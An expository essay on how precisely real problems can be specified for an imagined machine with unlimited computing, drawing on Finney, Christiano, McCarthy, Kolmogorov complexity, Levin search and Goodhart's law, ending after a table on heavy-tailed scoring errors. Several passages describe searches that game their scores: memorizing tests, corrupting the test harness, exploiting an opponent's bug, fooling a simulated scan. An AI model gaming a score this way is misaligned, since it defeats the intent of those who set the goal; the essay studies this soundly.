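# Stating Real-World Problems Precisely, and Whether Unlimited Computing Would Solve Them

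## The machine that answers any precise question

Thought experiments about unlimited computing help show how much of a problem would remain if any calculation could be done instantly. Some problems are hard only because the search is long. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors for a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but finding the factors may take longer than anyone can wait. Other problems are hard before any search begins, because nobody can yet write a program to check the answers. No one can write a program that determines from a proposed drug's formula whether it cures Alzheimer's disease, let alone one that determines from a plan for the next thousand years whether the result would be good. Most practical problems involve both difficulties.

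### Finney's genie

In October 1996 the American programmer Hal Finney sent an early version of the idea to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. In Finney's *Infinitely fast computer* (1996), a genie hands over a machine much like an ordinary computer, programmable in C or Lisp, but with infinite memory and infinite speed. Any program that would eventually finish does so instantly, and any other program runs until the owner stops it. Finney asked how hard it would be for a typical programmer with this machine to write a program that passes the Turing test (holding a typed conversation so well that a judge takes it for a person), or better still a superintelligent program. He also asked where the programmer would start, what research would have to come first, and whether anyone could do it at all.

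He asked because nanotechnology seemed likely to bring enormously fast parallel computers, and he wanted to know how much of the difficulty of building an AI was due to a lack of speed. Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, recalled a year later that the few people who replied thought a few days of programming might be enough, but he himself found it hard to say what the first program would be.

The machine removes every obstacle that programmers usually complain about, but someone still has to write a precise question.

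### The million Einsteins

Paul Christiano, later a prominent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), built this leftover difficulty into the rules of a thought experiment. *Asking Precise Questions* (Christiano, 2011), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from a future Isaac Asimov described, in which machines do all the technical thinking and people only look for questions to ask them. Asimov's machines could handle loosely worded questions, but Christiano imagines a box that accepts a question only as a *scoring program*, which takes any candidate answer and returns a number measuring how good it is. The box then looks for the input with the best score it can find, doing as much for each question as a million Einsteins could do by cooperating for a century.

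The machine's owner may not ask it to "analyze the result of this experiment," but may ask for the values of ten parameters that best explain the data, or for a short program that predicts the data. Turning the first request into either of the others takes some scientific work. To ask for the parameters, for example, someone has to choose a model that contains them and a measure of fit, such as the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed values. If the model leaves out the real cause of the result, the machine will return the best ten values for the wrong model.

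Similarly, Christiano disallows a request for a program that plays the board game Go well, but allows a request for one that beats a particular existing Go program even with a nine-stone handicap (a very large head start). One reader objected that perfect play is well specified. That is true, because the rules determine which positions are won, and a long enough calculation would work out all of them. However, "well" means something short of perfect, and players would disagree about how far short. Naming an opponent removes that disagreement, but a program could then fully satisfy the request by exploiting one bug in that opponent to win every game.

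Christiano also asked what someone could do with the box if it answered only once. He guessed that they would get no theory of everything, no AI of any sort, and no solution to any real problem facing humanity. A commenter pointed out that a scoring program can add up the scores of a million separate answers, so the owner could pack a million questions into one but couldn't ask follow-ups. This seems to be right, and if so, Christiano's pessimism rests on how few important questions anyone can write as scoring programs today, rather than on a shortage of answers. He hoped that with unlimited access, early answers would help people state later questions.

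### Five towns

Suppose a driver wants the shortest route through five towns, starting in any of them and visiting each once. A candidate answer is an ordering of the five names. The model of the world is a table of ten road distances, one for each pair of towns. The scoring program takes an ordering, looks up the four distances along it and adds them. If the distances are 12, 7, 20 and 9 kilometres, the program returns −48, the negative of the total, so that shorter routes score higher. The *specification* consists of the form of the candidates, the model of the world and the scoring program. A *precise question* is one that somebody could write out as a program in this way, so that nobody has to use judgement to tell what counts as an answer.

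*Exhaustive search* then finishes the job without any insight. It tries every candidate up to some length and keeps the one that scores best. Five towns have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orderings, which is nothing. Seventy towns have about 1.2 × 10^100. For comparison, Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer*, an entry in a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, suggests that clever use of our whole universe might yield about 10^100 computations before physics calls a halt. Yet the specification has barely changed. The table has grown from 10 distances to 2,415, and the sum from 4 terms to 69. (Far better methods than exhaustive search exist for this problem. With unlimited computing nobody needs them.)

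Even the driver made some decisions that are easy to miss, such as filling the table with kilometres rather than minutes and not requiring the route to end where it began. Because the driver asked only about distance, the 48-kilometre route is a correct answer even if it crosses a mountain pass in January.

A commenter on Christiano's post proposed writing the most comprehensive quality-of-life score he could devise and asking the box for the steps that would maximize it over his lifetime. A reply listed the same three parts as before: a precise description of the man's existence, the steps he is capable of taking, and a set of measures whose blind maximization would be good for him. He answered that only the measures were really his job, because a box that clever could work out the rest about him, as it could learn the rules of Go. He admitted this was something of an abuse of the hypothetical,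 and it is. A scoring program has to return a number for any list of steps, and it can't do that unless it already contains, or can compute, what those steps would do to this particular man. The ten distances supplied that information in the five-town case, but nobody has a similar table for a man's life.

### How to tell whether a question is precise

The idea of defining a problem by its test is much older than Christiano's box. McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well-defined if there is a test that can confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. The test may run forever on a wrong solution. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the paper in 1952, when he was still thinking about machines in general and not programmable computers. On his account, solving a problem means running its test backwards.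 Given a test function f and a desired result r, the solver must find an n for which f(n) = r. One way is to try the integers in order, which McCarthy likened to seeking a proof of a conjecture by checking every possible English essay.

His test only passes or fails a candidate, and he complained that plain enumeration makes no allowance for partial success. A scoring program does, since it can rank two imperfect answers. This matters a lot for a finite box, even one full of Einsteins, because a score can show the searcher that it is getting closer to a good answer. It hardly matters for exhaustive search with unlimited computing.

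McCarthy added that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined in his sense. His example was a problem with more or less satisfactory answers and no way of deciding, in a reasonable time, whether the answer in hand could be improved on. If somebody has written a rule for scoring answers and the only obstacle is the time needed to compare every alternative, unlimited computing makes the problem well-defined. But if "satisfactory" is a feeling people have when they see an answer, nobody has written such a rule, and extra speed doesn't help.

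The Alignment Forum's *Unbounded analysis* proposes a test for telling which case someone is in: "Can I write code yet?" It imagines a philosopher who holds that an ideal chess program should evaluate the ideal goodness of each move, and who gives that quantity a symbol so that the paper looks formal. A programmer then tries to build the program. She writes the code that reads moves and draws the board, using random numbers for move goodness in the meantime, but she can't write the module that is supposed to compute goodness because the symbol never stood for anything definite. She could have found that out sooner by trying to write a few lines of the module on a whiteboard.

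A reader of Christiano's post worried that "precisely formulated" was not itself precisely defined. Others answered that a question qualifies if someone can write it as input for a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. There are at least two ways to do this: supply a scoring program and ask for the input that scores best, or supply a program known to halt and ask for its output. With unlimited computing the two are equivalent, since a short wrapper program converts either into the other, and the choice of programming language makes no difference beyond a fixed effort of translation. This definition looks right, but it doesn't establish whether a precise question is the one anyone meant to ask.

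### Unlimited computing and hypercomputers

Finney's machine is more powerful than he seems to have intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, suggested connecting it to an ordinary PC, which passes it any program. If the program halts, the fast machine sends a message back at once, so the PC waits one second and prints "Doesn't halt" if no message has come. Together they solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can do this for every program. The description of the machine can be consistent if the PC is separate, though Bostrom doubted that it was. A contradiction could arise only if the fast machine can run the combined system itself, because a program could then use it to determine whether that same program halts, and do the opposite.

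Sullivan (1997), in *Re: Genius Dogs*, replied that "infinitely fast computer" covers several concepts, and that one respectable concept is a machine with an oracle for the halting problem, an extra component that determines in one step whether a given program halts. A still stronger machine has an oracle for the halting of oracle machines, and so on. Arbital's *Hypercomputer* uses that name for any imaginary device that answers questions no finite computer could settle, however large, and calls it exceptionally unlikely that the physical universe contains one. Finney dismissed the objection, writing that the machine didn't exist anyway and that his point was how hard it would be, logically, to come up with a method.

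*Unlimited computing* here means the imagined ability to run any program that halts, however long it takes, and get the result at once. To rule out Bostrom's trick, the owner sets a limit in advance, as large as she likes, on the number of steps in the run. A *hypercomputer* can do more. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Unlimited computing can check every even number up to any stated limit, but a hypercomputer can settle the conjecture by reporting whether a program that searches for a counterexample, and stops when it finds one, would ever stop.

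The difference also appears in questions that seem straightforward. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that it isn't always possible to find the shortest program that does some complicated task, because shorter candidates may run forever without anyone being able to prove it. The question becomes answerable if it limits how long the program may run.

The extra power seems to help very little with curing diseases. *The NP genie*, a 2018 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, asks which program's halting would be most useful for civilization to know about, and whether such knowledge could cure cancer or solve global warming. A halting oracle still accepts only programs, so someone would first have to express the problem of curing cancer as a program. Aaronson then imagines a genie that takes questions in plain English and answers in at most 1,000 characters, but only by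 pointing to ordinary evidence that any competent person can check. Human judgement replaces the scoring program, which makes questions easier to ask but means the owner gets whatever answers pass human checking. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz replied that people are poor checkers, because the plans that would solve climate change are not the same as the plans that sound good to humans.

### What the machine leaves to people

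McCarthy writes in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (early 1960s, reissued by him in 1996) that "One can understand a problem completely without having any method of solution." The driver in the five-town case understood the problem completely but had no idea which route was shortest. If curing a disease were like that, the machine would do nearly all the work, and people would only have to type in the problem.

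It is unclear whether stating a practical problem precisely is as hard as solving it. Specifying a cure may take most of the biology needed to find it, in which case unlimited computing would save much less work than it seems to. Or a good test may usually be much easier to write than a good answer is to find, as with factoring.

If stating the problem does turn out to be the hard part, can abundant computing produce solutions when nobody has stated the objective? There is some reason to think so, because natural selection produced people without a program that scored intelligence. But the owner of Finney's machine would want a solution to her own problem, not just something intelligent, and it is not obvious how the machine could search for one if she has never managed to write the problem down.

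## What unlimited computing does with a precise question

Once somebody has written a scoring program, the rest of the method takes only a few lines of code. The owner picks a length limit n so that the number of candidates is finite. The machine then goes through every string of zeros and ones up to n bits long, shortest first and in numerical order within each length. It runs the scoring program on each string, keeps the string if its score beats the best so far, and prints the last string it kept. Strings that don't encode a proper candidate get the lowest score. A limit of 3 bits gives 15 strings to try (counting the empty one), and a limit of 1,000 bits gives about 2 × 10^301, all of which a machine with unlimited computing can try.

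The scoring program has to halt on every string, or the search will hang on the first string where it doesn't. McCarthy allowed for tests that may run forever by having his machine switch between candidates before their tests finish. It might run the test on the first candidate for one step, then on the first two for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, so that no endless test holds up the others. The machine eventually reaches a correct answer if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and no program can detect this in every case.

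In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, McCarthy (1982) recalled that he had been trying to clarify what a "problem" is. Even in 1952, solving problems by working backwards from the test alone, without other facts about the world, "didn't seem promising" to him. It isn't promising on a real computer, because trying everything takes far too long, but unlimited computing removes that objection.

### Proofs

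In a formal system, a proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The scoring program checks each statement and returns 1 if they all pass and the last one is the desired theorem, and 0 otherwise.

David Hilbert hoped in the 1920s for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given mathematical statement is true, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. However, as Aaronson recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Kurt Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that a machine can always determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, by trying every possibility. With binary symbols, this takes about 2^n trials. For n = 1,000, no real computer would finish before the universe decayed into black holes and radiation.

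Gödel wrote that a machine able to do this quickly could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions. One would just choose n so large that, if the machine failed, there would be no reason to think about the problem further. In a footnote, he made an exception for postulating axioms.

Finney's machine would give Gödel what he asked for, but perhaps not the understanding mathematicians want. A commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* imagined a 100-page formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) that is harder to understand than the hypothesis is to prove directly. Another recalled that a computer found much of the first proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra, and that it took about two years for someone to understand it well enough to present a version people could follow. The machine's owner can ask for the shortest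 proof, which may help a little, but nobody has a program that scores how much a proof would teach a mathematician.

### Programs that pass tests

Yitz (2020), in *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power?*, asked LessWrong readers what they would do with a laptop that runs any program at any finite speed. One comment describes how to find a program from examples of what it should do, by running every program shorter than X bits on the example inputs for time Y and keeping the one whose outputs come closest to those in the examples. The total running time is about Y × 2^X.

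The top answer recommends something similar, but asks for the shortest and fastest program that passes every test. It asks for the shortest because a program can pass by memorizing the test cases. Suppose there are 100 tests with 20-bit answers, and the rule the owner has in mind takes 5,000 bits to write as a program. A table of the 100 answers takes little more than 2,000 bits, so the table wins. With 1,000 tests the table needs about 20,000 bits and loses to the rule, unless some other unintended program is shorter still. The answerer conceded that when data are scarce, the smallest program may still be a table. (Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, also favours short programs.)

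Requiring speed excludes programs that are practical only on an unlimited computer. But the shortest program and the fastest are usually different, so somebody has to decide how much extra running time to accept for a shorter program. Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised for a slightly different purpose, makes this trade-off in one way. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it as running all programs side by side, giving a program l bits long a share 2^−l of the time, and checking whatever they print. A program of length l that takes t steps, including the check, then delivers its answer after at most about 2^l × t steps in total. One extra bit of length therefore increases this limit as much as doubling t. The owner also has to decide whether this trade-off suits her.

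In a language such as C or Python, some candidate programs can also corrupt the test harness (the code that runs and records the tests) or make it report wrong results. The answerer suggested a language with no flexibility at run time, perhaps Haskell. Even then, the laptop may reproduce a bug from the standard Haskell compiler, and a search through every program will surely find it, so he advised cross-checking the results. He also worried that some candidates might amount to conscious minds, which the search would run and discard.

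Apart from that last worry, the machine worked correctly in these cases. It returned the program with the best score, but the owner wrote "passes these tests on this equipment" when she meant something else.

### Perfect play

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last match wins. A candidate answer is a table giving a move for each pile size, and there are 1 × 2 × 3^8 = 13,122 such tables. The scoring program plays a table against every possible sequence of replies and returns 1 if the table always wins. Exhaustive search finds a winning table for the first player.

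Working backwards is quicker. A player facing no matches has already lost. A player facing one, two or three can take them all and win. A player facing four must leave one, two or three, and so loses. By the same reasoning, a player facing eight loses, so the first player should take two from the ten. Claude Shannon described this procedure for chess in 1950, and it works for any game of this kind that has a finite number of positions and always ends.

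The answerer on LessWrong proposed finding the strongest Go program by having all possible programs compete. A commenter objected that so much computing could find the best moves directly, but the answerer replied that this doesn't always help. In the video game StarCraft, for example, a complete table of best replies would be too big for our universe, and the laptop would be too slow to consult during a match. If the owner wants something she can use on an ordinary computer, her question has to include limits on size and speed. Those limits may rule out perfect play, and the score then has to determine which imperfect play is best.

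### What stays out of reach

Unlimited computing does not solve the halting problem. Searching for proofs has the same limitation, because a statement with no proof of up to a billion symbols may still have a longer one.

Some statements have no proof or refutation of any length. The continuum hypothesis, which Georg Cantor put forward in 1878, is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute it, so the machine would find neither a proof nor a refutation, however high its limit. A hypercomputer could determine that both searches go on forever, but mathematicians would still have to decide whether to add the hypothesis, its negation, or neither as an axiom, which is the exception Gödel made in his footnote.

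The halting problem also prevents us from answering an unrestricted request for the shortest program that does some task, because shorter candidates may still be running. *Complexity in the Universe* (Bennett 1994) explains that a string that looks random might be the output of a small, very slow program that eventually halts, though nobody can predict that it will.

No method, however clever, can compute the length of the shortest program for every string. If a program could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one that no program under a million bits can print. But the second program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, so it would be printing a string that no program that short can print.

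A time limit removes the difficulty but also changes the question. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a very short program can search for a proof or disproof of a hard conjecture by trying every proof in turn, but it will be very slow. The shortest program that finishes in time may be one that prints a proof stored inside it.

### How much information the answer can contain

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) presents it as a measure of the information in a single object, such as a novel, whereas Shannon's theory measures an average over the messages from a known source. A million zeros contain very little information by this measure, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly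 contain about a million bits, because no program does much better than listing them. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

This makes it possible to compare a question with its answer. Let S be a scoring program that always halts, let n be the length limit, and let x be the first of the best-scoring strings of at most n bits. Take the shortest program that prints S and n. By definition its length is K(S, n). Attach the search loop described at the start, which tries every string in order and prints the first one with the top score. The combined program prints x, and its length is K(S, n) + c, where c covers the loop and the code that joins the two parts. The constant c is the same for every S and n. The shortest program for x can't be longer than this one, so

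K(x) ≤ K(S, n) + c.

The bound is a case of a standard theorem about computable functions, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states as "transforming x does not increase its information content". So all the information that identifies the answer was already in the question, except for a fixed amount in the search loop. The derivation doesn't depend on running time, so the bound holds however long the search takes. A table of best moves for Go would need some 10^170 entries, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most that of the rules of Go plus a constant, perhaps a few pages of code in total.

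It matters that x is the first of the best-scoring strings. If S gives every string the same score, a winner drawn at random probably contains about n bits of information, but those bits come from the draw. To pick the thousandth winner instead of the first, the owner has to supply the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) relies on the same fact, that an element's rank in a computable set is enough to define it.

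According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), no deterministic algorithm can increase the information that one object contains about another by more than a constant, and a randomized algorithm can do so only with negligible probability. So if a question contains no information about how one patient's tumour differs from other tumours, the answer won't contain any either.

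A commenter on Yitz's question similarly guessed that to simulate a complex system, people must already have at least as much information as its Kolmogorov complexity, so some important problems would still need a lot of physical fieldwork. This is right for an exact simulation of one particular cell. It is too strong if any typical cell or a rough approximation would do, because the description can then leave out most of the detail.

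The constant c can also hide a lot of information. At a discussion of Bennett's ideas, someone asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever the user presses "H". Bennett answered that if the operating system counts as part of the program, there is no problem. If it counts as part of the computer, the computer isn't simple, and the constant grows by the information in the genome. Finney's machine arrives empty, so its constant is small. Christiano's million Einsteins may already know a good deal of biology, in which case the owner wouldn't have to include it in the question.

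### What the computing adds

The answer contains no new information, so its value must come from something else. Bennett's notion of *logical depth* suggests that it comes from the computation needed to produce the answer. An object's depth is roughly the number of steps needed to produce it from a near-shortest description. Bennett gives the exact definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012): a string is d-deep, with s bits of significance, if every program that prints it in less than time d is at least s bits longer than it needs to be.

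Coin tosses are shallow, because a program that lists them runs quickly. A million zeros are shallow too. The second million digits of pi may be deep, though nobody has proved it. They look random, and no known program that prints them is both small and fast. A small program can compute pi, discard the first million digits and print the next million, but it is slow.

For questions and answers, the useful version of depth is relative. An object y is deep relative to x if all the near-shortest programs for computing y from x are slow. If factoring is as hard as it seems, the two 300-digit prime factors of a 600-digit number are deep relative to that number. A programmer can write a fast program for finding them by storing one factor in it, but this adds about 1,000 bits. With unlimited computing, the programmer can instead use a slow program that doesn't need those bits, and so never has to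 come up with them.

Bennett calls an input "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation that eventually halts. Such an input need not be deep, since it contains no evidence that anyone has done the computation. Many precise questions seem to be like this. In Aaronson's example, the largest known prime in 2011 was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" picks out exactly one number, and a program could certainly find it, but nobody would call it a known prime. Aaronson's explanation is that people know a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but no method for the second that is provably as fast. *Computation and Civilization* (Bennett, 2013) describes this sort of predicament as "having information but not being able to take advantage of it".

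### Whether asking is as hard as answering

The bound compares only lengths, and length is a poor guide to effort. It therefore doesn't prove that stating a question is as hard as answering it, even if the question must already contain the answer's information.

In many practical cases the bound is also low. A chemist can write the structure of a typical small drug molecule on one line, in a few hundred bits, so the bound requires the question to contain only that many bits, less a constant. A program that determines whether a molecule cures Alzheimer's disease would presumably be vastly longer, because a cure takes so much to describe. The bound doesn't require that extra length, since a question with almost no biology in it could satisfy the bound.

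Asking a question is as hard as answering it when the question has to include the answer. Someone who already knows the answer x can write a scoring program that gives 1 to x and 0 to everything else, but they learn nothing when the machine returns x. Most useful questions instead specify the answer by a property it has, so the person asking doesn't need to know which string has that property.

A short specification can still be hard to discover. Hilbert was asking for a "mechanical procedure" in the 1920s, but mathematicians had no agreed definition of one until Church and Turing supplied theirs in the 1930s. Turing's definition fits on a page or two, but finding it took major work in logic. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" when it is computationally hard to get from the object to a near-shortest description of it. Short descriptions of what people want may be similarly hard to find. People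 can often recognize a good example long before anyone has a short rule that covers it.

In other cases the question is easy to write but the answer is very hard to find. Factoring is one example, and P versus NP is the general case. As Aaronson presents it, P is roughly the class of problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n^2. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in such a time, even if they are very hard to find. Sudoku puzzles belong to NP, as does the search for a proof of limited length. If P = NP, programs could efficiently solve any problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. Aaronson compares this to a world where anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved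 it. If they are right, there are problems for which the owner can write a quick check and unlimited computing would do nearly all the work of finding a solution.

Not every problem in NP is hopeless for real computers. *Complexity no Bar to AI* stresses that the hardness results concern exact solutions in the worst case. People have solved instances of the travelling salesperson problem, the general form of the five-town route problem, with up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474% of the best possible length, so unlimited computing could improve it very little.

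P versus NP is also about how long a check takes to run, but the owner of Finney's machine only has to write the check. In Go, for example, nobody knows a quick way to check that a strategy is perfect. The obvious check plays the strategy against every possible opponent. Because the rules of Go fit on a page, the code for that check is short, and the machine runs it instantly. So a question can be easy to state precisely even when ordinary computers can't, in practice, find or check the answer.

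A commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* wanted to use his one question on P versus NP. If P = NP, he would ask for an efficient algorithm for SAT, a standard NP problem, with the power of n in its running time as small as possible. In a sense, Levin had already supplied an efficient algorithm. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that Levin's algorithm searches the space of all algorithms for a fast one, and that if P = NP, it would efficiently solve every NP-complete problem, the hardest kind in NP. But its running time includes a factor of 2^l, where l is the length of the fast program it has to find. For a program of just 1,000 bits, that factor is about 10^301.

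Hutter removed that factor. His algorithm runs the fastest program it has found so far while searching through all proofs for a better one. It accepts a program only with a proof that it is correct and a proven limit on its running time. Apart from the time needed to calculate that limit, the algorithm takes at most 5 times as long on any well-defined problem as the fastest program with such proofs, plus a constant. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the algorithm is of little use on a real computer. With unlimited computing, neither Levin's constant nor Hutter's would matter. But both algorithms still need a formal statement of the problem before they can start. Hutter writes of his guarantee, "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all."

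## What must be written down before the search can start

Suppose a woman has lung cancer and her doctor has a machine with unlimited computing. The doctor wants to ask it for a drug that cures this patient. The driver in the five-town case needed a form for the candidates, a model of the world and a scoring program, and the scoring program only had to add up distances from a table. The doctor's scoring program has to find the tumour and the patient in whatever the model produces, and then put a number on how well things turned out. So her specification has four pieces:

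1. the form of a candidate drug;
2. the laws of physics and the starting state of the patient's body;
3. a way to find "the tumour" and "the patient, alive and well" in a model made of particles;
4. a score that covers everything that matters about the result.

### The form of a candidate

The structure of a small drug molecule fits on one line of text. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) cites an estimate of more than 10^60 possible drug-like molecules. Real searches cover a tiny part of these. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, chemists can buy close to 100 billion listed molecules, and more than 4 trillion are accessible on demand.

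A candidate treatment should include the dose and schedule as well as the molecule, since a substance that cures at ten milligrams may kill at ten grams. The patient may also need two drugs together, an antibody, or modified immune cells. If the doctor allows only single small molecules, the machine will return the best one, with no sign of whether a better treatment lies outside the list. She could instead allow any set of laboratory instructions, but then the candidates would include live viruses, and the model would also have to predict what happens in the laboratory. Still, this piece is the easiest of the four, and a few chemists and doctors could probably agree on a reasonable form within weeks.

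### The laws and the starting state

Physicists have known the laws governing electrons and nuclei in ordinary matter since the 1920s, and the equations are short. Solving them exactly for more than a few particles takes far too long on a real computer, but unlimited computing removes that difficulty.

The starting state is much harder. A human cell weighs very roughly a nanogram and is mostly water, and a nanogram of water contains about 10^14 atoms. Each atom's position and velocity take six numbers to record, so one cell requires about 6 × 10^14 measurements. An instrument that made a billion measurements per second would need a week, and the atoms would have moved long before it finished. A 70-kilogram patient contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, which would keep the same instrument busy for more than a trillion years. (Quantum mechanics also rules out measuring an atom's position and velocity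 exactly at the same time, so these counts are only a rough guide.)

In the LessWrong discussion of the unlimited laptop, one reader planned to calculate how the human body works from its genes, then add chemicals to the simulation to find a cure for cancer. Someone replied that knowing physics and chemistry wouldn't be enough, because the programmer must also know what a cell is made of before she can simulate it. Otherwise she would have to describe her goal so precisely that only a manageable number of possibilities fit the known laws, which the replier thought incredibly hard and perhaps impossible. To simulate a brain, the same person suggested a shortcut: simulate a single embryonic cell perfectly and let it grow. That might produce a human body, but it wouldn't reproduce a particular patient's tumour, because the tumour's mutations arose partly by chance and somebody would have to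 take a biopsy to identify them.

Biologists have come furthest with JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a deliberately reduced genome. It is the simplest known living bacterium, with 452 protein-coding genes, whereas humans have about 20,000. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated its complete cycle of growth and division, which takes about 100 minutes. They used fluorescence images of cells to constrain the growth in the model, and the Illinois News Bureau reports that they repeatedly tested and refined the simulation against experiments. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, described how to build a more detailed model of the same bacterium, in which particles move under simulated forces. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with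 Bentopy* describes a later version, which contains 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules in a cell half the usual diameter. The composition of that version came from laboratory measurements.

The doctor may not need to describe every atom. She can measure what she can, have the machine run the model from every starting state that fits her measurements, and average the scores. This is a good use of unlimited computing, but she also has to say how likely each starting state is, because most arrangements of atoms that match a scan and a blood test aren't living bodies. If her measurements can't distinguish a tumour with a few drug-resistant cells from one without any, the best she can get is a drug that does well on average across both.

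### Finding the patient among the particles

Suppose the doctor already has the first two pieces, a complete list of candidates and a model that predicts where every atom in the patient's body will be after any treatment.

This would already be valuable, because the doctor could display the simulated patient on a screen and try existing drugs one at a time without risk to the real patient. But at ten simulated treatments a day, she would get through 3,650 a year, out of more than 10^60 possible treatments. To search the rest, she needs a program that evaluates the results for her.

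*Alignment as Translation*, a post on LessWrong, starts from almost the same assumption. It supposes that computing and data have become so plentiful that software can answer any query about an accurate physical model of the world. People would still need a way to specify what they want, because the model describes particles and has no built-in concept of a tree, a rock or a human.

The doctor's program would receive about 7 × 10^27 atomic positions for each moment. It could group the atoms into molecules by distance, pick out the DNA, read its sequence, and count as a tumour cell any cell that carries the mutations found in the biopsy. A very good team of programmers might manage this. But if a drug changed only the mutated letters of the DNA, the tumour would keep growing while the program counted zero tumour cells. The program would also reject a drug that made every tumour cell permanently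 harmless without removing the mutations.

"The patient" is harder to find than the tumour. The programmers can locate her at the start by her coordinates, as the body lying on a certain bed at noon. Proposals to simulate people who state the goal also depend on locating a marked object in a physics model. But the programmers can't keep track of her by following the same atoms, because her body replaces most of them over the years. They have to follow a pattern and decide how much it may change before it stops being her. If "alive" means having a heartbeat, the program will count a patient on a ventilator as alive even if her brain has stopped working. "Well" has no obvious physical definition. Even the "diamond maximizer" problem, which is to write a goal of making as much diamond as possible, has given researchers a lot of trouble, though diamond is only carbon atoms in a regular lattice.

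A commenter on the post asked why we should assume the model works only with particles, since a predictive model could contain objects at many levels, as human thinking does. The post's author answered that when data and computing are abundant, a model predicts better by representing the low level directly. He added that a model's own high-level concepts make the translation easier only as far as they resemble human ones. In any case, the doctor's free model contains only atoms.

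She could avoid particles by simulating her usual instruments. A PET scanner shows where tissue takes up labelled sugar, and many tumours take up a lot of it, so the score could depend on the simulated scan. But a drug that merely stopped the tumour cells from absorbing sugar on the day of the scan would also produce a clean image.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose the program can now count tumour cells reliably. The simplest score is the negative of that count a year after treatment. Cyanide scores very well, because the tumour dies with the patient. So the doctor requires the patient to be alive after five years, which still allows drugs that blind her or destroy her memory. The doctor adds sight and memory to the requirements, and has to keep adding more as other harmful treatments turn out to satisfy them.

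The doctor also has to specify how to weigh one outcome against another. If one drug gives the patient six more years with constant nausea and another gives her four good years, the program has to rank them, and patients would disagree about the order. The doctor can at least foresee some of these trade-offs and ask this patient about them.

She can't ask about harms that nobody has thought of. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. A doctor listing possible harms in 1950 probably wouldn't have included that cancer.

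A catch-all rule might help if it penalized any difference between the patient's body after treatment and her body before the cancer, since this would cover many harms that aren't on the list. But every body changes over five years, so the program would have to distinguish changes that matter, such as a lost memory, from changes that don't, such as new skin cells. That again requires a definition of "the patient, alive and well". The rule also doesn't cover harm to anyone else, including any daughters.

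### Why more searching can make things worse

An incomplete score may be good enough to compare a few familiar drugs but still fail badly in a search through 10^60 molecules. This is a case of Goodhart's law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes Marilyn Strathern's wording of it: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

How badly the score fails depends on its errors. Let V be a candidate's true value, and let the scoring program return V + X, where X is the error. The machine draws N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). On average, V and X each contribute half of the winner's score, because they have the same distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the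 highest of N is about √2 × √(2 ln N), or 2√(ln N). The winner's true value therefore averages about √(ln N), which keeps growing with N, but slowly.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly with their size than any exponential curve does. The table gives the winner's expected true value for several kinds of error. An average candidate has a value of 0.

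| Error in the score | N = 100 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 4.86 |
| Standard normal | 1.77 | 3.44 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | about 0.7 | about 0.03 |
| Cauchy | about 0.06 | about 0.000006 |

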